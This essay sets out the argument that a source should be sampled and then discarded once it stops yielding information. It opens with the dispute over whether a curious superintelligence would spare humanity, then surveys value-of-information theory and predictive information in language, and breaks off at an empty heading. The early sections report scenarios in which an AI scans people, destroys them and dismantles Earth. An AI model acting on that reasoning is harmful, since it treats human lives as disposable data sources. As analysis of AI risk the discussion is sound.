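# Diminishing marginal information value of studying a known source

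## The argument for sampling a source and then discarding it

Studying the same thing repeatedly usually teaches less each time. A naturalist learns more in the first week in an unfamiliar wood than in the hundredth. Most people would still keep the wood, because they value it for other things as well. But an observer who valued it only as a source of information would eventually have to ask whether they could learn more by using the land, energy and attention it takes up for something else. One answer is that such an observer should study the thing thoroughly, keep good notes and then get rid of it. Writers on artificial intelligence have argued this most forcefully, in a dispute where the thing being studied is humanity.

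### Musk's claim that curiosity would protect people

Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that an AI with the goal of understanding the universe would preserve humanity because humanity is interesting. Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* reports him saying that April that such an AI was unlikely to annihilate humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe". In July he presented his new company, xAI, on the same basis. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as saying in a Twitter talk on 14 July that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that the solar system's other planets, moons and asteroids are probably less interesting even when combined. NBC San Diego reported that Musk preferred relying on the AI's curiosity to explicitly programming morality into it.

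Musk explained this reasoning at more length in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, released on the Dwarkesh Podcast and Collison's show, Cheeky Pint. He said that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to be curious, and that a curious AI will want humanity to continue so it can see where humanity goes next. Patel asked whether people are really the most interesting collection of atoms, given what an AI could turn those atoms into. Musk replied that people are at least more interesting than rocks, and that many copies of the same robot add little. He said the AI would gain very few extra robots by eliminating humanity and would "lose the information associated with humanity". He acknowledged that this was a matter of probabilities.

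That last phrase covers two different losses. One is the loss of what there already is to know about people's bodies, languages, history and institutions. The other, which Musk mentioned next, is that the AI could no longer see how humanity might evolve. A good enough archive could prevent the first loss, but it could prevent the second only if somebody could work out humanity's future from it.

The claim was still current in the autumn. 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese digest of Musk's October interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, summarises him as saying that a curious AI would treat human civilisation as a high-value specimen of evolution, and would watch people from a distance as people watch chimpanzees in a reserve. "Specimen" is the compiler's word and may not be Musk's, but it fits the reasoning. Most specimens are dead, so valuing humanity as one would not require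 keeping people alive.

### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander replied three days after the Twitter talk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He summarized his reply by saying that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies".

Some parts of the longer version of the argument apply even if the AI always has more to learn from us. An AI could be interested in people without wishing them well. It might find human suffering more instructive than human flourishing, or let half the population flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might also be interested in the wrong part of us. If fingerprints turned out to be the least predictable thing about people, it might grow fingers in vats and ignore the rest.

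Alexander writes that scientists have occasionally made colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, and once they had seen it, went back to other experiments, such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns. An AI that found human flourishing interesting would likewise learn a good deal about it and then want to study something else. Leaving society intact is also an inefficient way to study it. Dissecting a few thousand people, learning the basic principles and then running simulations might work better, and the simulated people could be as crude as the residents of the computer game SimCity, who have little more than traffic preferences. Alexander predicts that the AI would scan everyone, vaporise the originals as an inconvenience, run many rough simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones, lose interest in the whole subject, and take the Earth apart to build a particle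 accelerator.

Alexander's prediction is partly joking, and he doesn't estimate how quickly an AI would learn what people have to teach. Discarding the rats is also easier to justify than discarding humanity, because a laboratory can breed another happy colony, while an AI that had dismantled the Earth would have only its scans. But his reply does identify the gap in Musk's reasoning, which is that if people are interesting, a curious AI has a reason to study them only while there is something left to find out.

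An older version of Musk's idea has the same gap. In the LessWrong discussion *The value of preserving reality*, a comment on a 2010 talk about superintelligence argues that an agent should not be hasty with its environment, in case it destroys some value it has not yet discovered. The agent therefore would not replace complex systems such as humans with computer chips "without first analyzing them". The word "first" limits the argument, which gives the agent a reason to preserve humans only until it has finished analyzing them.

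### The terms of the argument

A *source* is anything that an agent can observe repeatedly to get data, such as a population, a forest or an archive. To *sample* a source is to observe part of it or observe it for a limited time. A *record* is a description or physical piece of the source that the agent stores and that may outlast the source. *Discarding* a source means destroying it, or using its matter and energy for something else, so that nobody can observe it again. The *marginal information value* of a source is the value of one more observation, given everything the agent has already observed.

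A family buys a house with an old apple tree in the garden. None of them likes apples or cares how the tree looks, but they plant a few fruit trees in the next field every winter and want to know how apples do in that soil. In the first year they learn when the tree flowers and whether it suffers from canker. By the fourth they know that it crops heavily one year and lightly the next. By the fifteenth, another note hardly changes what they plant. The tree is the source, their fifteen seasons of watching are the sample, and their notebook and the leaves pressed in it are the record. If they cut the tree down to make room for a shed, they discard the source. The *opportunity cost* of keeping it is what the space, and whatever else the tree takes up, would yield in the best other use, which here is the shed.

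The argument concerns marginal value, which is what further study would add. The family may have learned more from the tree than from everything else in the garden, and still have nothing left to learn from it next year that is worth the wait. Musk's comparison of humanity with rocks concerns total value. Humanity could well be more interesting than every planet and moon combined, yet an AI that already knew people thoroughly might gain more from a first close look at one of those moons than from another century of watching humanity.

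### Four premises

With these terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. The agent values the source only for the information still to come from it.
2. That value falls steeply once the agent has learned the source's regularities.
3. Records, simulations or other sources can supply what remains, or nearly all of it.
4. Keeping the source costs more than the remainder is worth.

The conclusion is that sampling the source and then discarding it is better than preserving it indefinitely.

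Let V be the value of everything the agent could still learn by keeping the source, S the part of that value that substitutes could supply (minus the opportunity cost of using them), and C the opportunity cost of keeping the source. Discarding is the better choice when V − S < C. Premise 2 is a reason to think that V is small, premise 3 is a reason to think that S is nearly as large as V, and premise 4 is the inequality itself. Showing that a source is inexhaustible is therefore not enough to justify keeping it, because a simulation might supply the same lessons. But even a tiny V − S can justify keeping a source if C is even smaller.

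Premise 1 describes an unusual agent. The premise leaves out moral reasons for keeping a source and the gains from trading with it, because the question is what information alone would justify. *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, a 2012 request for material on LessWrong, similarly asks for arguments that destroying humans would lose something irreplaceable, and sets aside the economic case that AIs would do better to trade. In one reply, a commenter who had interviewed the novelist Vernor Vinge reports his suggestion that machines might keep people as a kind of backup system, since people would build machines again if they all disappeared. That may be a good reason to keep people, but premise 1 excludes it because it would hold even if they had nothing left to teach.

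The premise also requires an agent that wants to learn, rather than one that wants to have no open questions. Alexander imagines an AI that seeks complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system and achieves it by emptying the solar system. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, makes the same point about Musk's question of where humanity will go, which is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Such an agent would discard people before studying them. The argument for sampling first concerns a better-behaved agent that regards an unanswered question about a living source as a chance to learn.

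A real superintelligence might not be curious at all. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of chess programs, which win without feeling any drive to win. An AI could likewise test hypotheses without anything like fascination. Premise 1 could still apply to it, because an agent with no curiosity can value information that helps it choose better, as the family value the tree for the sake of their planting.

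Premise 2 depends on the difference between learnable structure and noise. The apple tree's cropping in alternate years is structure, because knowing about it helps to predict the next crop. The exact spot where each windfall lands is close to noise, and a family who recorded it every autumn would keep getting new data and learn almost nothing. People will always do something new, but that helps Musk's side only if the new things help to predict or understand something else. Musk's stronger argument is that humanity changes, so the regularities an AI learns in one century may fail in the next. If they do, V can rise again after it has fallen, and Alexander's AI will have moved on too soon.

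Several writers support premise 3, but they have different substitutes in mind. Alexander's AI relies on scans and simulations. If Anyone Builds It describes an AI that cares about its own history and is content to store people's brains, or a digital file of how their atoms used to be arranged. Alexander also wonders whether, after a thousand years of studying humans, an AI might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting, and Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement argues that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds to study would not be human. These substitutes fail in different ways. A scan preserves one moment but not what would have come after it. A simulation can continue past that moment, but a crude one will go wrong wherever the real source depended on something the designer left out. Lizard-people might teach an AI plenty about minds in general but nothing about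 what humans would have done. How much that matters depends on whether the agent wants to know people for their own sake or, as one participant in the 2012 discussion proposed, to predict what aliens might be like.

Musk and his critics disagree most directly about premise 4. Musk told Patel that an AI would gain very little by eliminating people, which amounts to saying that C is tiny. Mowshowitz objects that rocks are the wrong comparison. An AI trying to make the universe as interesting as possible will compare humanity with everything else it could do with the same resources, and leaving people alone to see what happens is unlikely to be the best option. He adds that if the problem with robots is that they are all the same, the AI can make them different from one another. This is a fair correction to Musk's test, but it does not show that C is large. People use a very small share of the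 atoms and energy that would be available to an AI with access to the whole solar system, and one commenter in the 2012 thread thought that storing much of humanity, or at least detailed scans of it, would take few resources on that scale. Such easy storage supports premise 3 if the AI stores scans, but weakens premise 4 if it stores people.

### "Dominates" and "better on average"

Saying that sampling and discarding a source *dominates* preserving it would be a stronger conclusion than saying it is better on average. In decision theory, one option dominates another if it turns out at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. (Game theorists call this weak dominance, and keep "strict dominance" for an option that does better in every case.) An agent that has a dominant option doesn't need to know how likely each case is. An option that is only better on average can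 do worse in some cases, as long as its advantage in the others, weighted by their probabilities, makes up for it.

Suppose keeping a thoroughly studied source takes 1 unit of resources, and the source will yield either nothing new or one surprise worth 50 units that no record could have supplied.

| | Nothing more to learn | One surprise worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the source | −1 | +49 |
| Discard it | 0 | 0 |

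Discarding does better in the left-hand case and much worse in the right-hand one, so it does not dominate. If the surprise has probability p, keeping the source is worth 50p − 1 on average, so discarding is better when p is below one in fifty. The agent should discard the source if p is 1 per cent and keep it if p is 3 per cent, although in both cases it will most likely learn nothing more.

Discarding the source would again dominate keeping it only if the right-hand case were impossible, either because the source could never again teach anything useful or because substitutes could supply whatever it taught. Even the slightest downside to keeping the source would then be enough reason to discard it. Alexander's prediction requires a weaker assumption, that an AI judges further surprises from people to be too rare, or worth too little, to justify the matter and energy that people use.

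## What one more observation is worth to a decision-maker

The second premise of the argument is that the value of studying a source falls steeply once an agent knows its regularities. How steeply it falls depends on how the agent will use the data.

In decision theory, the *value of information* is the payoff an agent expects if it chooses after seeing some data, minus the payoff it expects if it chooses without them. If u(a) is the payoff from action a, which also depends on facts the agent is unsure of, then

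value of the data = E[max E(u(a) | data)] − max E(u(a)),

where E means an average weighted by probability and max means the figure for the best available action. The first term averages over everything the data might turn out to be, because the agent has to put a value on them before seeing them. Leaving aside the cost of collecting them, data never have negative value, since the agent can always ignore them. But they have positive value only if they might lead the agent to choose differently.

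Suppose the family with the old apple tree must choose between apples and plums for one large planting. Apples will gain them 10 if the soil suits apples and lose them 10 if it doesn't, while plums will gain them 0 either way. They are 90 per cent sure that the soil is suitable, so apples are worth 8 on average. They could first watch the old tree for a year to see whether it stays free of disease, which it does seven years in ten in suitable soil and three years in ten in unsuitable soil. A healthy year would raise their confidence to 95 per cent and a diseased year would lower it to 79 per cent. They would learn something about the soil, but they would plant apples in both cases, so the year of watching is worth nothing to them. Two diseased years would leave them 62 per cent sure, and they would still plant apples. They would switch to plums only after three diseased years, which would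 lower their confidence to 41 per cent. There is a 6 per cent chance of that, and switching would then gain them 1.7 on average, so three years of watching are worth 0.1.

### Estimating a fixed quantity

Many decisions are less all-or-nothing. The family might want to estimate how much fruit an average tree yields in that soil, and a small error would do them less harm than a large one. Statisticians often represent this harm as a loss equal to the square of the error. *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss* (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 2013) defines the value of information in this setting as how much it reduces the expected loss.

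In their simplest example, the agent's initial uncertainty about the quantity follows a normal distribution, and each observation equals the quantity plus independent normal noise. Let both variances be 1. The agent's best estimate is the average of the values it still considers possible, weighted by probability, and its expected loss is the variance that remains. The reciprocal of that variance, called the precision, starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each observation. After n observations the variance is therefore 1/(n + 1), and the nth observation has reduced the expected loss by

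1/n − 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n(n + 1)).

The first observation reduces the loss by 0.5, the tenth by about 0.009 and the hundredth by about 0.0001. After n observations the remaining loss is 1/(n + 1), and no number of further observations can reduce it by more than that. After 99 observations, everything the agent could still learn about the quantity is worth 1 per cent of what it was worth at the start.

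A noisier source loses its value more slowly because each observation provides less information. If the noise variance is 100 instead of 1, the first observation reduces the loss by only about 0.01, but the hundredth still reduces it by 0.0025, and half of the original loss remains after a hundred observations.

Bikhchandani and Mamer also worked out when marginal value declines for other kinds of data. With squared-error loss, it declines if and only if the expected remaining variance falls by smaller and smaller steps. They also give a sufficient condition that is easier to apply. It holds when the agent's best estimate is a linear function of a running total of the data and the correlation between any two terms in that total is between 1/(2m + 1) and 2/(m + 2), where m is the number of observations the agent's prior knowledge is worth. In the example above, m is 1 and the correlation is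 1/2, which is between 1/3 and 2/3. With standard priors, the condition also covers estimating a proportion from yes-or-no observations, a rate from counts, and the variance of normally distributed data.

These results concern an agent that decides in advance how many observations to make. An agent that decides each year whether to keep a source needs a stronger condition, that the next observation is worth less than the last one whatever the last one showed. If that holds, the agent can stop the first time another observation would cost more than it is worth. The normal example meets this condition because the remaining variance depends only on the number of observations.

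Estimating a proportion can fail the stronger condition. Suppose the family want to know what share of apple trees in the district have canker, and their current knowledge is equivalent to having seen 20 trees, one of them diseased. If the next tree is healthy, the one after it will be worth a little less to them than that tree was. If it is diseased, the one after it will be worth about two-thirds more, because they will have reason to doubt their low estimate. Bikhchandani and Mamer looked for cases that satisfy the stronger condition under a wider range of loss functions, and found only the normal-distribution example. An agent that gives up on a source as soon as the next observation doesn't seem worth making may therefore be stopping too early.

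### Choosing between a few hypotheses

The value of information can fall much faster when an agent has only a few hypotheses to tell apart and a few actions to choose from. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, showed that the marginal value of the nth observation is then, for large n, approximately

c(1 − ρ)ρⁿ/√n.

The constant c depends on the agent's payoffs and prior beliefs. The number ρ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on how well the source's data distinguish the hypotheses.

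To see where ρ comes from, take two hypotheses, H and L, which give an observation x the probability densities h(x) and l(x). For each observation the agent calculates the ratio h(x)/l(x) and multiplies all the ratios together. It acts on H if the product is at least some threshold k, and on L otherwise. If L is true, the agent makes a mistake only when chance has pushed the product up to k. For any t between 0 and 1, this is the same as the product to the power t reaching kᵗ. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a positive quantity reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level. Because the observations are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so

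probability of a mistake ≤ M(t)ⁿ/kᵗ, where M(t) = ∫ h(x)ᵗ l(x)¹⁻ᵗ dx.

The smallest value of M(t) over all t is ρ, which stays the same if H and L are swapped. It equals 1 if the two hypotheses predict the same data and approaches 0 as their predictions overlap less. Moscarini and Smith refined this upper bound into a close approximation, which added the √n. The agent's expected shortfall relative to knowing the truth shrinks at the same rate as its chance of a mistake, and so does the value of the next observation.

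Suppose the data are normal with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 1 under H and 0 under L. Multiplying out the exponents gives M(t) = exp(−t(1 − t)/2), which is smallest at t = 1/2. So ρ = exp(−1/8), or about 0.88, and each observation removes roughly 12 per cent of the remaining shortfall.

The table compares this case with the estimation example. The agent at first considers H and L equally likely and loses 2 for a wrong choice, so the expected loss starts at 1, as it does in the estimation example.

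| Observation | Value when estimating a quantity | Value when choosing between H and L |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 10th | 0.0091 | 0.020 |
| 25th | 0.0015 | 0.0019 |
| 50th | 0.00039 | 0.000058 |
| 100th | 0.000099 | 0.00000008 |

The two columns differ little for the first couple of dozen observations. After that, the agent choosing between H and L is almost certain which is true, so one more observation will almost never change its choice. The agent estimating a quantity can still improve its estimate slightly with each observation.

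The difference matters most when data are cheap. Moscarini and Smith found that an agent paying a constant low price p per observation will buy about log p/log ρ of them. In the example, a tenfold fall in the price adds only about 18 observations, and a millionfold fall only about 110. An agent estimating a quantity would instead buy about three times as many observations after a tenfold fall, and a thousand times as many after a millionfold fall. If an agent keeps a source in order to observe it, whatever it gives up by doing so is part of the price. If Musk is right that an AI would give up very little by sparing people, it would therefore spare them for much longer when refining an estimate than when choosing between a few hypotheses.

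Further observations also lose value faster when each one is more informative, because fewer are needed to settle the question. If the two means are two standard deviations apart instead of one, ρ falls to 0.61, and a tenfold fall in price makes only about five more observations worth buying. With more than two hypotheses, Moscarini and Smith showed that ρ comes from the pair that is hardest to tell apart, because nearly all the remaining risk of error in a large sample comes from confusing those two. Adding hypotheses that differ only slightly moves ρ towards 1, so the value of further observations falls more slowly.

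### Why the first observations can be worth the least

In the orchard example, the first two years of watching were worth nothing and the third was worth something. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz drew attention to this kind of pattern in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984). *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates and extends their theorem. The original version assumes that there are finitely many possible facts and signals, and that the signals' probabilities and the agent's best action both change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. The marginal value of the first small amount is then zero, because a slightly informative signal shifts the best action only slightly, and a slight shift away from an action that was already best gains almost nothing. So if larger amounts of information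 have any value, the marginal value must rise before it can fall.

In an example with whole observations from Bikhchandani and Mamer, an agent is 99 per cent sure that a statement is true, receives signals that are each right 95 per cent of the time, and must report a probability under squared-error loss. The second signal is worth nearly four times as much as the first. One contrary signal would leave the agent fairly confident that the statement was true, but two would make the statement much more likely to be false than true.

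Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, tested a consequence of this in the laboratory. Students had to guess whether a jar was red or blue, and 60 of its 100 balls matched its colour. Each student got four free draws and could buy up to five more. A student who has seen three red balls and one blue gains nothing by buying two more draws, since even two blue balls would only produce a tie. But if the student has seen two red balls and still has two free draws to come, buying a single draw can help, because the three draws together could change the guess. As the theory predicts, students who already had reason to favour one colour bought more draws when they knew that more free ones were coming. Similarly, another observation of a source that seems to offer no more useful information may be worthless by itself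 but become valuable once data arrive from somewhere else.

The slow start also depends on which information the agent gets. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) measures the amount of information by how far, on average, it moves the agent's beliefs. If the agent always gets the most useful information of a given amount, even the first small amount has positive value, and marginal value never rises. But if the agent always gets the least useful information of that amount, the first small amount has no value for almost any prior belief.

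The family could send a soil sample to a laboratory whose test detects unsuitable soil only one time in ten but never gives a false alarm. The test provides slightly less information than one year of watching the tree, when information is calculated from Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Yet the test is worth 0.1, as much as three years of watching, because a single alarm would prove that the soil is unsuitable. An agent that can choose what to examine in a source is therefore less likely to face a long run of worthless observations than one that can only watch.

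An agent that finds the next observation worthless can't conclude that further study of the source is worthless too. A confident agent may need several surprising observations in a row to change its mind, and those observations are valuable only together.

Chade and Schlee construct a case in which each observation is always worth more than the one before. The agent can bet as much as it likes on one of two hypotheses, and it bets more as it grows more certain, so the stakes rise faster than the remaining doubt shrinks. This requires unlimited payoffs. If there is a limit to how much an agent can gain from answering a question, the values of all its observations can't add up to more than that limit, so the value of one more must eventually approach zero. This holds for any kind of data, but the agent can't infer from it how long the decline will take.

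### When the question changes

The exponential fall that Moscarini and Smith found applies when the decision problem stays the same as observations accumulate. *The Statistical Information Contained in Additional Observations* (Mammen, 1986) considers the most that extra observations could be worth at each sample size n, whatever the decision. For sources that a limited number of parameters can describe, this maximum gain from one more observation shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. Moscarini and Smith explain that the maximum is taken over all priors and all payoffs within fixed limits, so the decision problem can differ from one sample size to the next.

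In the normal example, the agent has settled whether the mean is 0 or 1 by the hundredth observation. But if it had to decide between means of 0 and 0.2, with the same stakes, it would still have roughly a one-in-six chance of getting it wrong. The hundredth observation would be worth 0.0024 for that decision, about 30,000 times as much as for the original one. By the ten-thousandth observation, the agent would have settled that question too, and would need one ten times finer for more observations to be useful.

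Mammen's rate therefore applies to an agent for which ever finer distinctions matter as much as the first coarse one. Fine distinctions rarely matter that much in practical decisions. With squared-error loss, halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter, which is why the value of an observation in the estimation example falls roughly as 1/n² instead of 1/n. But an agent that wants to understand a source for its own sake, as Musk imagines, might care about fine details as much as broad outlines, so the value of each new observation could fall much more slowly for that agent.

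For sources too complicated to describe with a limited number of parameters, the greatest possible gain from one more observation falls even more slowly, or not at all. Le Cam (1974), in *On the Information Contained in Additional Observations*, gave examples in which this gain never approaches zero as the sample grows. Wiklund (2020), in *Information in additional observations of a non-parametric experiment that is not estimable*, found an intermediate case, in which the agent knows only that the probability density of the data never drops below a certain level. The greatest gain then shrinks as 1/√n, so the ten-thousandth observation can still be worth about a tenth as much as the hundredth. Wiklund also notes that when the agent knows nothing about the density, there is always some question that n observations cannot answer but one more makes trivial. An agent that asks only a few questions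 may never need to ask that one, so how fast a complicated source loses its value depends partly on how much of its structure the agent cares about.

The value of one more observation also falls steeply only if the source stays the same. In all these models, the hundredth observation concerns the same fixed facts as the first. If the soil in the orchard changed from year to year, old observations would go out of date and the family's uncertainty would stop shrinking.

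The observations must also be independent of one another once the underlying facts are given. Otherwise, a later observation can be worth more than an earlier one. The family can't tell from a single crop that the old apple tree bears heavily only every other year, so the second crop is worth more because they can compare it with the first. Errors shared by all the observations instead make further observations worth less. Suppose that half of the noise variance in the estimation example comes from a peculiarity of this one tree that affects every crop. Ten observations then reduce the expected loss from 1 to 0.35, and no number of further observations can bring it below a third. The family would still be unsure about apple trees in that soil, but they would learn more by looking at a different tree.

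## How much there is to learn from a source

The value of an observation to a decision-maker depends on the decision. An agent that is curious about a source may have no decision in mind, so it needs some other way to measure how much it can still learn from the source. The amount of data is not an adequate measure, because most of it may be noise.

### Noise and structure

An agent that already knows a coin is fair has nothing to learn from its tosses, because no toss helps to predict any other. This is true even though the coin's Shannon entropy, or average unpredictability, is one bit per toss, the most that any coin can have. A record of a million tosses takes a million bits to store.

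Now suppose the coin is bent, and the agent considers every chance of heads from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. A thousand tosses then contain about 726 bits on average. Roughly 721 of those are noise, which would remain even if the agent knew the coin's bias exactly. The other 4 or 5 are information about the bias. A million tosses contain about 721,000 bits of noise and 9 bits about the bias, so a thousand times as much data only about doubles what the agent learns about the coin.

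Written text has structure on many scales. In *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby point out that spelling helps a reader predict the rest of a long word, grammar constrains how words combine, and the first few pages of a book give some idea of what the last page will be about. Even an unpredictable detail can make later text more predictable. For example, a reader can't predict a detective's surname before it first appears in a novel, but can then expect to see it again.

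Bialek and his co-authors want a measure of complexity that is low for both constant and random output. A source that always produces the same symbol has no entropy and a fair coin has the maximum, but a very short description covers everything predictable about either.

### Predictive information

In a longer paper, *Predictability, complexity and learning*, the same three authors define *predictive information* as the amount that a source's past data reveal about its future data. Let H(T) be the entropy of T successive observations. If the past and the future were unrelated, the entropy of both together would be the sum of their separate entropies. Anything they have in common makes the joint entropy smaller. The predictive information that T past observations give about T′ future ones is therefore

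H(T) + H(T′) − H(T + T′).

If the source's statistics stay the same over time, this quantity must grow more slowly than the data:

1. Over a long run, entropy grows in proportion to the number of observations, at a rate of h per observation. So H(T) = hT + R(T), where the remainder R(T) grows more slowly than T.
2. In the formula for predictive information, the proportional parts cancel, because hT + hT′ − h(T + T′) = 0. This removes the noise and leaves R(T) + R(T′) − R(T + T′).
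3. If the future is very long, adding T more observations to it hardly changes its remainder. The last two terms then cancel as well.
4. The predictive information about the whole future is therefore R(T), which grows more slowly than T.

For the bent coin, h is 0.72 bits and R(1,000) is about 4.4 bits. If a source has any noise, the useful share of the data approaches zero as the data accumulate. Bialek and colleagues call this a law of diminishing returns, and they pass on a senior colleague's remark that it is an argument for "changing fields before becoming too expert". They stress that the law does not depend on observers running out of time to use what they learn, since the calculation includes predictions about an endless future.

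The gain from one more observation is R(T + 1) − R(T). It equals the average number of extra bits the agent needs to describe the next observation because it doesn't yet know the source perfectly. On average, the gain never rises, because more past observations can't make the best possible prediction worse. The gain eventually approaches zero.

### Three rates of growth

Bialek and colleagues showed how differently R(T) can behave by simulating three chains of a billion "spins", each pointing up or down. In the first chain, neighbouring spins influenced each other with a fixed strength. In the second, that strength changed at random every 400,000 spins. In the third, distant spins also influenced each other, and all the strengths changed at the same intervals. Total entropy rose in almost a straight line for every chain. The remainder after subtracting that line was constant for the first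 chain, grew logarithmically for the second, and grew as a power law for the third.

Predictive information is *bounded* if it cannot exceed some limit, however long the source is observed. In the chain with a fixed strength, the latest spin contains everything that helps to predict the next one, so a longer record does not improve the prediction. Predictive information is also bounded for regular cycles. If a family know that their apple tree crops heavily every second year, but not whether those are the odd or even years, they can learn only one bit from its cropping pattern.

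Growth is *logarithmic* if a fixed number of unknown quantities, or parameters, govern the source. With K parameters, predictive information is approximately (K/2) log T. The error in estimating a parameter typically shrinks as 1/√T, so four times as much data halves the range of plausible values. That is one more bit of knowledge about each parameter. With natural logarithms the answer comes out in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits, and its derivative gives the gain from one more observation:

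gain ≈ K/(2T).

For a source with 100 parameters, the gain is 0.05 nats after a thousand observations and 0.00005 nats after a million.

Growth follows a *power law* if predictive information increases as T raised to some power between 0 and 1. This can happen when no fixed list of parameters describes the source and more data keep revealing finer detail. In Bialek and colleagues' example, an agent learns a probability curve knowing only that it is smooth, and predictive information grows roughly as √T. The gain is then proportional to 1/√T, so a thousandfold increase in data reduces it by a factor of 32 instead of 1,000.

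The table compares a 100-parameter source with one whose predictive information is exactly √T nats. The totals for the 100-parameter source are rough because the formula leaves out smaller terms.

| Observations so far | Next gain, 100 parameters | Total, 100 parameters | Next gain, square root | Total, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 345 | 0.016 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 461 | 0.005 | 100 |
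| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 691 | 0.0005 | 1,000 |

After a thousand observations of each source, an agent would prefer the 100-parameter one, because it would have learned more from that source so far and would learn more from the next observation. After a million, the square-root source would be ahead on both counts.

The logarithmic formula applies only once observations far outnumber parameters, which may never happen. Bialek and colleagues estimate that a patch of brain tissue involved in recognising objects has about 5 billion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while a person gets at most about a billion examples to learn from in ten years. They suggest the brain may do better to treat such a problem as if it had no fixed list of parameters. A forest or a society could also have a finite number of parameters and still behave like a power-law source for as long as anyone observed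 it.

### Which kind of source is human language?

Most of the evidence about people comes from their writing. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked English speakers to guess the next letter in pieces of text and counted their guesses. He thought extra context stopped helping after about 100 letters, which would make predictive information bounded. Hilberg reanalysed the results in 1990 and argued that uncertainty about the next letter was still falling, in proportion to 1/√N after N letters. Adding up those gains gives predictive information that grows as √N, an idea now known as Hilberg's conjecture.

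Dębowski's *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* described the square-root law as roughly verified only for strings of up to 50 letters. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) sets out an implausible consequence of the original conjecture. If uncertainty kept falling in that way, it would eventually reach zero, and a reader with enough of the text could predict the rest with certainty. A relaxed version of the conjecture allows some noise to remain and requires only the predictive part to grow as a power law.

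Later measurements cover far longer texts. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, cites compression-program estimates of about 0.8 for the power in collections of a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The figure hardly varies between languages, even those with very different scripts. But compression programs can give misleading results. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) notes that Lempel-Ziv coding, a common method, produces something like a power law even for a source with a fixed number of parameters. Another coding method did distinguish language from this simpler source, with power-law growth for language and logarithmic growth for the simpler source.

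Language models allow a more direct test. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) used Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B to estimate how much information the two halves of a passage share. In Wikipedia and books from before 1919, the shared information grew as a power law with passage length, over thousands of tokens. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) replayed Shannon's guessing game with four smaller models. On web text, the models' predictions were still improving after about 10,000 characters, although more slowly than the early data had suggested. On poetry, the predictions seemed to level off. The difference could come from the poems themselves or from the models' training data.

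Scheibner and colleagues also counted pairs of characters without using a model, and found slight correlations between characters thousands of places apart. So the long-range structure isn't just an artefact of the models. But pair counts can't show how fast predictive information grows. Chen and colleagues built two kinds of artificial source whose pair correlations weaken with distance at the same rate, even though the information shared between the two halves of a sequence grows as a power law in one and logarithmically in the other.

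*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) connects this structure to how fast language models learn. The correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and a model can use it only if it stands out from chance variation in the training data. More data reduces this variation, so the model can use more distant context. The researchers measured how quickly correlations weaken with distance and how quickly extra context reduces uncertainty. They used these measurements to predict how fast a model's errors would fall as its training data grew, and the predictions closely matched the results for small models trained from scratch.

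For Wikipedia articles, they found that the uncertainty that more context could remove falls as n^−0.265, where n is the number of preceding tokens. If this trend continued, predictive information would grow as n^0.735. That exponent is between the 0.5 of Hilberg's square root and the 0.8 from compression. They found a similar rate in a collection of children's stories, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the stories, so this result is weaker evidence about people.

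Language models improve as a power law with more data, but this would be weak evidence by itself. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments in which models improved in the same way on random walks, which had no explicit power-law structure. Dębowski notes that if predictive information grows with a power of 0.8, one theory predicts that a model's avoidable error falls in proportion to the amount of training data to the power −0.2. However, Kaplan and colleagues measured about −0.095 in 2020, using much larger collections of text.

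Language therefore seems to behave like a power-law source over the lengths researchers have measured, but the exponent is uncertain. Nobody has shown that the growth continues indefinitely, and a finite sample can't show it.

Predictive information can grow as a power law even when the remaining lessons are shallow. Dębowski illustrates this with an artificial source called the Santa Fe process, which resembles a text that keeps reporting results from an endless list of coin tosses, mentioning some positions on the list much more often than others. Once a reader has learned that toss 7 was heads, they can predict what the text will report whenever it mentions toss 7 again. There are always more positions to come across, so predictive information grows as a power law, although each new position teaches the reader only one more arbitrary fact. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026)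 offers a different explanation for real text, in which predictions keep improving slowly because the reader is still working out the underlying grammar.

This matters for the claim that a curious AI would keep people around. If what remained to learn about them were mostly names, addresses and family histories, an AI that wanted general principles might lose interest long before it ran out of predictive information.

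### Observers with limited computing power

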